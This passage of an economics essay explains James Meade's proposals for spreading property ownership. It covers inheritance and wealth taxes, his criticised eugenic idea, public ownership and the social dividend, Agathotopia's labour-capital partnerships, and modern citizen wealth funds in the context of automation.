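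Education was Meade's other route to spreading property, since it raises earnings and so the ability to save. By one estimate he cited, the money invested in Americans' education came to 40 per cent of the country's total capital in 1957. Free elementary schooling had been a great equaliser, but Meade was less sure about universities because they select the ablest students. If high earnings went increasingly to the able, and they then accumulated property, equal opportunity could make society more unequal. He also saw that automation might make it most productive to train a few technicians very thoroughly. Efficiency and equality would then conflict in education, as they do in wages.

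A more direct method is to give people capital. Britain's Child Trust Fund gave £250 at birth to most children born between September 2002 and January 2011, and £500 to those in poorer families. Under a 2025 law, the United States government similarly puts $1,000 into an investment account, known as a Trump Account, for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. Parents and others can add up to $5,000 a year. At a return of 5 per cent, the $1,000 alone would grow to about $2,400 in eighteen years, while a child whose parents paid in the maximum every year would have about $143,000. Many of those parents would have saved the money anyway, but the scheme is still closer to Skelton's idea than to Meade's, because it gives everyone some property without narrowing the gap.

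In his essay *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expected AI to shift income from labour to capital. He proposed that large companies hand over shares worth 2.5 per cent of their value each year, to be distributed to all adult citizens along with the proceeds of a land tax. This would dilute the biggest holdings and build up the smallest, as Meade's programme was meant to do.

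### The eugenic proposal

The last of the six measures in Meade's programme was eugenic. He described himself as a radical in politics "but a believer in Eugenics". He wanted to use voluntary means to reduce the number of children born to people with low earning power relative to those with high earning power. Public health services would make contraception available to everyone, with particular attention to "problem families", and the tax system would favour high earners with children over those without. He reasoned that as society removed unfair advantages, earnings would increasingly reflect innate ability, and that children partly inherit this ability.

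In discussing inherited ability, Meade used figures from the psychologist Cyril Burt, which showed that the children of parents with very high or very low IQs were closer to the average than their parents. In a note added in 1992, Meade acknowledged severe criticism of the "slipshod and unprofessional" way Burt had collected and presented the figures. Meade still thought that any inherited component of intelligence would show the same drift towards the average.

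The rest of Meade's argument does not depend on the data or the policy. The growth equation contains no genetics, and the gift tax would spread property just as well if ability were not inherited. If the rich had more children and the poor fewer, large fortunes would be split more ways, but Meade treated this effect as incidental. His account of automation also counts against the proposal. A new machine can cut the wage from 7 to 6 without making any worker less able, so low pay is poor evidence of low innate ability. Discouraging births among low earners also fits poorly with a programme meant to give everyone equal standing. Free access to contraception is easy to defend without that policy, as something people want for themselves.

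### Would the spread last, and would the rich stay?

If property were equalised tomorrow, it would not stay equal. Some people would save more or invest better, and some would sell. British housing shows how this can happen. Between 1918 and 1981, the proportion of households in England and Wales renting from private landlords fell from 76 to 11 per cent, while home ownership and council housing grew. The sale of council houses then helped to raise home ownership to 68 per cent by 1991. But over the next twenty years, Alvaredo and colleagues note, private landlords doubled their share of the housing stock from 9 to 18 per cent, while the shares of owner-occupiers and social housing fell. They therefore expect rising house prices to do less to equalise wealth in future.

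Repeated redistribution is a better answer to this than forbidding people to sell, because property that its owner cannot sell provides much less independence. Meade's tax on gifts and inheritances would redistribute property once a generation, which makes it far more durable than a single grant of capital. It would not affect a fortune that grows very large within one lifetime, which is one reason he also wanted an annual tax on wealth.

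Meade raised the other objection: able and enterprising people might move to countries that let them keep larger fortunes. He thought this would force some countries to reform more slowly, and that liberal countries needed to reform at broadly the same pace to avoid controls on movement. Adam also lists the mobility of the richest among the problems of an annual wealth tax. A tax on receipts is harder to avoid by emigrating. It doesn't tax what an able person earns, and if it applies to everyone living in the country, as Ireland's does, parents who move abroad gain little unless their heirs leave too. Governments can also tax people after they leave. Under British rules in force since April 2025, long-term residents who emigrate remain subject to inheritance tax for three to ten years.

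Keeping political support for progressive taxes on property may be harder than keeping taxpayers from moving abroad. In 1964 Meade pointed to Sweden, which taxed capital gains, wealth, gifts and bequests progressively, and implored his British readers not to object that "It can't be done." Sweden abolished its taxes on gifts and inheritances at the end of 2004 and its wealth tax in 2007.

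## Public ownership, the social dividend and Agathotopia

A government can use the revenue from taxes on large fortunes to buy property and keep it, instead of spending the money on other things or passing it on to people with little property. In Meade's socialist state, workers earn the efficient wage and profits go to the state as owner. The state can pay out these profits as a social dividend, an equal and unconditional sum for every citizen.

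### What the state manages and what it owns

A state can run an industry and still owe somebody else its full value. When Britain's postwar governments nationalised the coal mines and the railways, they compensated the old owners with government bonds. The state got the mines and trains, and the old owners went on drawing an income, now in the form of interest. Meade therefore measured public ownership in two ways. Let K now be the value of all the land, buildings, machinery and stocks of goods in the country, Kₛ the part that public authorities manage, and D the national debt. Then

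share managed by the state = Kₛ/K

net public ownership = (Kₛ − D)/K

Meade estimated that Britain in the early 1960s had £50,000 million of real property, of which the state managed £21,000 million, or 42 per cent. The national debt was £28,000 million, so the state owed £7,000 million more than its property was worth, and its net ownership was −14 per cent of the country's property. Private citizens held £57,000 million, more than all the real property in the country, because their wealth included the government's debts to them. Meade concluded that Britain was a "semi-Socialist State" in its management of property and an "anti-Socialist State" in its ownership.

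Net public ownership is still negative. On the official measure of public sector net worth, the British state in the mid-2020s owed several hundred billion pounds more than it owned. This puts net public ownership somewhere between −5 and −10 per cent of the country's total wealth of roughly £12 trillion, though the official measure counts some financial assets that Meade left out. The state also manages far less than it did, because it sold the gas, electricity and telephone industries in the 1980s and 1990s.

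In an endnote, Meade described the opposite case, in which private businesses would manage practically everything and compete for profit, while the state financed them through loans or investment trusts that held their shares. Kₛ would be close to zero and net public ownership close to 100 per cent. He gave this idea much more prominence twenty-five years later.

### Why Meade wanted both kinds of ownership

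If the state owned everything and shared out the profits, people would have the same incomes as if each owned an equal part of the country's property. In the invented economy of 100 workers, each would get 14 after automation under either system. The two systems differ when the country needs to invest. Suppose it needs 300 for new machinery. A state that owns the property can hold back 300 and pay each worker 11. Under equal private ownership, each worker receives the full 14, and nobody is rich enough to save a large amount. If they save less than 300 in total, the government has to raise taxes to make up the difference, and higher tax rates weaken incentives.

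By that reasoning the state should own everything. Meade did not go that far, because citizens would then lose the security and independence that come from owning property. He tested the opposite extreme with a thought experiment in which the government prints £1,000,000 of national debt for every citizen and raises taxes by enough to pay the interest. Everyone becomes a millionaire with the same net income as before. At 5 per cent, the interest would be £50,000 a head. National income in 1959 was about £370 a head, so taxes would have to take more than 99 per cent of people's total income, including the interest. Everyone would stop work to live on their capital, and the economy would halt.

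Between the extremes, the first few thousand pounds of private property give people considerable independence for little extra tax. Each further addition gives less security and harms incentives more. Meade inferred there must be a best point, but admitted he could not say where it was and was not sure he could even define it. He had only "a hunch" that Britain's net public ownership should be much higher than −14 per cent.

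The thought experiment exaggerates the cost of private property, because a privately owned factory earns its own return and taxpayers do not have to pay it. But when profits go to private owners, the state cannot use them in place of taxes.

### How the state could acquire property

The state could acquire property through a single large levy on private wealth. Meade thought this would work only if people believed the levy would never be repeated, because the fear of a second one would stop them saving. They would believe this only if the first levy were large enough to make a second unnecessary, and a levy that large would be extremely difficult to assess, collect and get through Parliament.

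Meade preferred a budget surplus every year, which the government would use to pay off debt or buy assets that earn an income. The money would come from a progressive annual tax on wealth. If two people each have £100,000, one in safe bonds that yield 3 per cent and the other in a new business that yields 12 per cent, an income tax of 25 per cent takes £750 from the first and £3,000 from the second. A wealth tax of 1 per cent takes £1,000 from each, so the person who took the risk keeps all of the extra return. The rich might save less, but this didn't worry him, because the government would save the proceeds, so the country's total saving would not fall.

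A permanent surplus could depress demand and cause unemployment. Meade proposed offsetting this effect with easier credit and small cuts in the taxes that most reduce spending. The budget had to be in surplus only on average over the years, so a government could still run a deficit in a slump.

The greater difficulty is the time it would take. An annual tax of 2 per cent on all private wealth, with the government saving all the revenue, would need about forty years to raise net public ownership from −14 to 50 per cent, assuming private fortunes and public holdings would otherwise grow in step with the country's total property. That is a heavy tax, and at least eight successive parliaments would have to resist spending the money.

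One reason to build public property alongside the welfare state is that people would still need pensions and hospitals in the meantime. Another is that the two support each other, since the state could use its rising property income to cut taxes or pay larger benefits without giving up any other spending. An equal dividend is also a poor substitute for services that people need unequally, such as medical care. Meade's final programme of 1964 therefore kept the welfare state and added six measures, none of them a social dividend: the budget surplus, the reformed death duties, their extension to gifts, the help for small savers, and the educational and eugenic policies.

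### The social dividend since 1935

Meade had already set out the core of his 1964 argument in *Outline of Economic Policy for a Labour Government* (1935), as Van Trier shows in *From James Meade's 'Social Dividend' to 'State Bonus'*. Meade wrote that the state could bring about much greater equality only by acquiring property without owing compensation for it. It could then divide the income from that property between new investment and a dividend to the public. The paper grew out of his work for a Labour Party policy committee, and he hoped to publish it as a pamphlet. His colleagues G. D. H. Cole and Evan Durbin advised against publication, and it did not appear in print until 1988.

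His interest in such payments may go back further. Atkinson and Weale write that "a much loved but somewhat eccentric maiden aunt" introduced the young Meade to the works of Major C. H. Douglas, whose social credit movement wanted the state to give people money to spend. Meade soon gave up Douglas's economic theory but kept his interest in payments to citizens. In 1948 he described Lady Juliet Rhys-Williams, who had published a detailed scheme in 1943, as the first to propose the idea, and many readers concluded that he had got it from her.

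Van Trier distinguishes three purposes of the dividend in Meade's writing. It could reduce poverty and inequality. It could steady the economy, if the state paid more in a slump and less in a boom. And it could give everyone a share in the income from publicly owned property, as an alternative to spreading private property. The first two conflict, because people cannot rely on an income that the government varies to control inflation.

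*On Citizen's Income and related topics*, a compilation of Meade's writings with commentary, records his long-running attempts to find a way to pay for the dividend. In 1975 he thought that a dividend at the level of the basic means-tested benefit would need an income tax of 50 per cent. He suggested charging 75 per cent on the first slice of earnings instead, so that the rate on the rest could be below 50. Most workers earn more than the first slice, so the high rate would not affect their decision to work an extra hour, but it would affect the lowest earners, who would keep a quarter of each extra pound. By 1989 he estimated that funding an adequate dividend wholly from income tax might raise the basic rate from 25 to 80 per cent, which he called intolerable.

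Meade proposed to fund the social dividend from property. In "Topsy-turvy nationalisation", a 1989 article, he imagined a state that had paid off its debt and gone on saving until it owned a large "National Asset", mostly in shares. The state would receive the income from this asset and leave management to private firms, whereas under ordinary nationalisation with compensation it had managed industries without getting much income from them. An openDemocracy essay on citizen ownership reports that Meade's ideal was for the community to own about half of the nation's assets.

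The invented economy shows how much difference this would make. Suppose the state pays out its whole share of property income equally among the 100 workers. A worker with no private property would then receive the following income:

| Net public ownership | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 6 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| 50% | 8.5 | 13 |
| 100% | 10 | 20 |

If the state owns half of all property, this worker gains 4.5 from automation instead of losing 1. A public stake of about 9 per cent is enough to prevent a loss. These figures assume that the state reinvests nothing. If it kept back a fifth of its income after automation to maintain and enlarge its holdings, the worker would get 11.6 instead of 13.

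A 50 per cent tax on property income would raise as much money as public ownership of half of all property. But the tax would also halve the return on new private saving, which public ownership leaves unchanged. The state has to acquire its half first, however, and the wealth tax that pays for it lowers the return on saving until that tax ends.

### Agathotopia

The subtitle of *Agathotopia* (1989) addresses it to "all capitalists and socialists who seek to make the best of both worlds". Meade presented it as a traveller's tale, which the abstract of *Agathotopy* retells. He sets out for Utopia, the perfect place, but cannot find it. On the way home he lands on Agathotopia, a good place whose inhabitants make no claim to perfection. Meade assumes they pursue their own interests, as people do elsewhere. Their firms compete in free markets, and each citizen may receive income from wages, two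 kinds of share and the social dividend.

The new element is the firm, which workers and investors run jointly as partners. In Meade's 1993 account, quoted by the P2P Foundation in *James Meade's Proposals for Labor–Capital Partnership*, investors own capital shares, which resemble ordinary company shares, and workers own labour shares. Both pay the same dividend, so a decision that raises it benefits both groups. The firm cancels a worker's labour shares when he or she leaves. If the partners agree to reinvest some of the income, each receives new capital shares equal in value to the dividend they have given up. This removes a familiar weakness of worker-run firms, which is that someone about to retire has no reason to vote for a machine that will pay off in ten years.

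Meade was improving on a scheme by the American economist Martin Weitzman, who hoped that profit-sharing would encourage firms to hire. If a firm's workers share 70 per cent of its revenue, however many they are, the owners keep 30 per cent of whatever an extra worker adds, so they always want more workers. But the owners also keep only 30 per cent of what an extra machine adds, so they buy fewer machines. Atkinson and Weale say that Meade quickly saw this flaw and introduced the two kinds of share to correct it.

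The partnership has its own difficulty with new recruits. A firm of ten workers might have an income of 100, divided among 70 labour shares (7 for each worker) and 30 capital shares, so that each share earns 1. An eleventh worker would add 6 to the income. If she received 7 shares like the others, the income of 106 would be divided among 107 shares. All the existing partners would lose a little, so they would have good reason to turn her away. If she received 5.5 shares, the 106 would be divided among 105.5 shares and everyone would gain, including her if she could earn only 5 elsewhere. But she would be paid about 5.5 for the same work that earns the other workers 7.

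Meade accepted that new recruits would earn less than established workers for the same work, and called the firms "discriminating" partnerships. The objection is that this breaks the principle of equal pay for equal work, and in practice the recruits would include a disproportionate number of young people and of women returning to work. The social dividend reduces the inequality. With a dividend of 7, the established worker's total income would be about 12 per cent higher than the recruit's, compared with 27 per cent without it. The dividend also gives workers an income that does not depend on how well their firm does. Cui Zhiyuan, whose summary appears in the P2P Foundation's *James Meade's Proposals for a Social Dividend*, sees the dividend as a replacement for the guarantee of a permanent job.

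Partnerships would protect workers from automation for a limited time. If new machines doubled a firm's income, its existing workers would share the gain through their dividends, whereas an ordinary employer could keep it all. But as those workers retired, the firm would hire successors on market terms. If automation had lowered what an extra worker adds, those terms would be worse, and within a generation they would apply to most of the staff. After that, workers without property would depend on the social dividend for their share of the gain.

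Meade's priorities changed a good deal between 1964 and 1989. In 1964 he expected employers to pay everyone the efficient wage, and he treated employee share schemes as a minor way of helping people to save. By 1989 his plan centred on workers as partners, and only new recruits had to accept pay equal to what an extra worker was worth. The social dividend, which he had earlier treated as a possibility under socialism, was now a main source of security. Its chief source of funding was public ownership without management, an idea he had earlier left to an endnote. Mass unemployment had returned to Britain in the meantime, which helps to explain his new interest in firms that would always want to hire.

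### Doubts about the partnerships

Economists were most sceptical about the labour-capital partnerships. Wadhwani (1987), in *Profit-Sharing and Meade's Discriminating Labour-Capital Partnerships*, reviewed an earlier version of the plan and argued that it might not reduce unemployment at all once wages adjust to it. He also doubted that firms or workers would want several tiers of pay for the same job, and he found the effect on productivity unclear. He thought that leaving wage decisions to each firm might even make an economy more prone to simultaneous inflation and unemployment. He considered the case for subsidising such partnerships far from conclusive.

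The International Economic Association held a conference on the economics of partnership at Windsor in September 1991, and Atkinson edited the papers, which were published in 1993 as *Alternatives to Capitalism*. The title of the paper by Jaroslav Vanek, a leading theorist of worker-managed firms, was "From Partnership with Paper to Partnership Among Human Beings", which implies that Meade had paid too much attention to share certificates. Atkinson and Weale think it debatable whether the mechanisms are "incentive-compatible", meaning that they would work as intended when people follow their own interests, and refer readers to the discussion by Frank Hahn and Amartya Sen in the 1993 volume.

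In the hiring example, existing partners gain most when a recruit accepts the fewest shares, so they have reason to understate what she will add to the firm. She may find this out only after she has joined. Competition between firms would limit the problem, but workers in a town with one large employer would have little protection. These objections do not apply to the National Asset, which a country could build up whether or not it reorganised its firms.

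### Public wealth funds in practice

In *James Meade, public ownership, and the idea of a citizens' trust* (2019), O'Neill and White trace Meade's influence on British policy debates and argue that his proposal is still relevant. A modest version came close to party policy in 1989, when Paddy Ashdown, then leader of the Liberal Democrats, backed a fund that would own 10 per cent of larger private firms on behalf of citizens, according to the P2P Foundation's *Citizen's Trust*. In the invented economy, a 10 per cent stake in all property was just enough to keep automation from making a worker without property worse off. Ashdown's fund would have owned a smaller share of all property because it left out land, housing and small businesses.

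Alaska and Norway have each tried part of the idea, and O'Neill compares Meade's plan to both in a University of York article. Alaska invests part of its oil revenue and has paid a yearly dividend to almost every resident, including children, since 1982. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared the state with similar ones and found no fall in overall employment, though more people worked part-time. This finding is encouraging, but the dividend has usually been between one and two thousand dollars, far too little to live on. It has also proved insecure. In 2016 the governor roughly halved it because of a budget deficit, and the state's supreme court upheld the decision.

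Norway's fund is a better test of ownership without management. It held about 1 per cent of the world's listed shares when O'Neill made the comparison and now holds about 1.5 per cent, spread over thousands of companies that it does not run. It pays no dividend to individuals. Instead, the government spends roughly the expected return, about 3 per cent of the fund a year, through its ordinary budget. Because the fund invests only abroad, Norwegians would receive part of the profits from automation even if all the leading firms were foreign. But both funds began with oil money, so neither government faced the hardest part of Meade's plan, which is taxing private fortunes for decades to build up the state's stake.

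Companies could also hand over shares directly. Altman's 2021 proposal would take 2.5 per cent of large companies' value each year and give the proceeds to individuals. If a public fund kept the shares instead, it would own half of those companies after about 27 years without any government running a surplus. The United States took a more limited step in August 2025, when the federal government acquired about 10 per cent of Intel, the chipmaker, without a seat on its board. The government owns part of Intel without managing it, but the stake is in a single company and provides no dividend for citizens. Meade's reasoning favours a much broader fund. Nobody knows whether the profits from AI will go mainly to the companies that develop it, to chipmakers, to landowners or to the firms that use it, and a fund with a stake in all property would receive a share in each case.

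If a fund of that size voted its shares, officials would have great power over private business, which Meade wanted to avoid. If it owned half of every company and never voted, anyone with just over a quarter of the shares would have a majority of the remaining votes. Citizens would receive half the profits, but rich shareholders could control large firms more cheaply than they do now.
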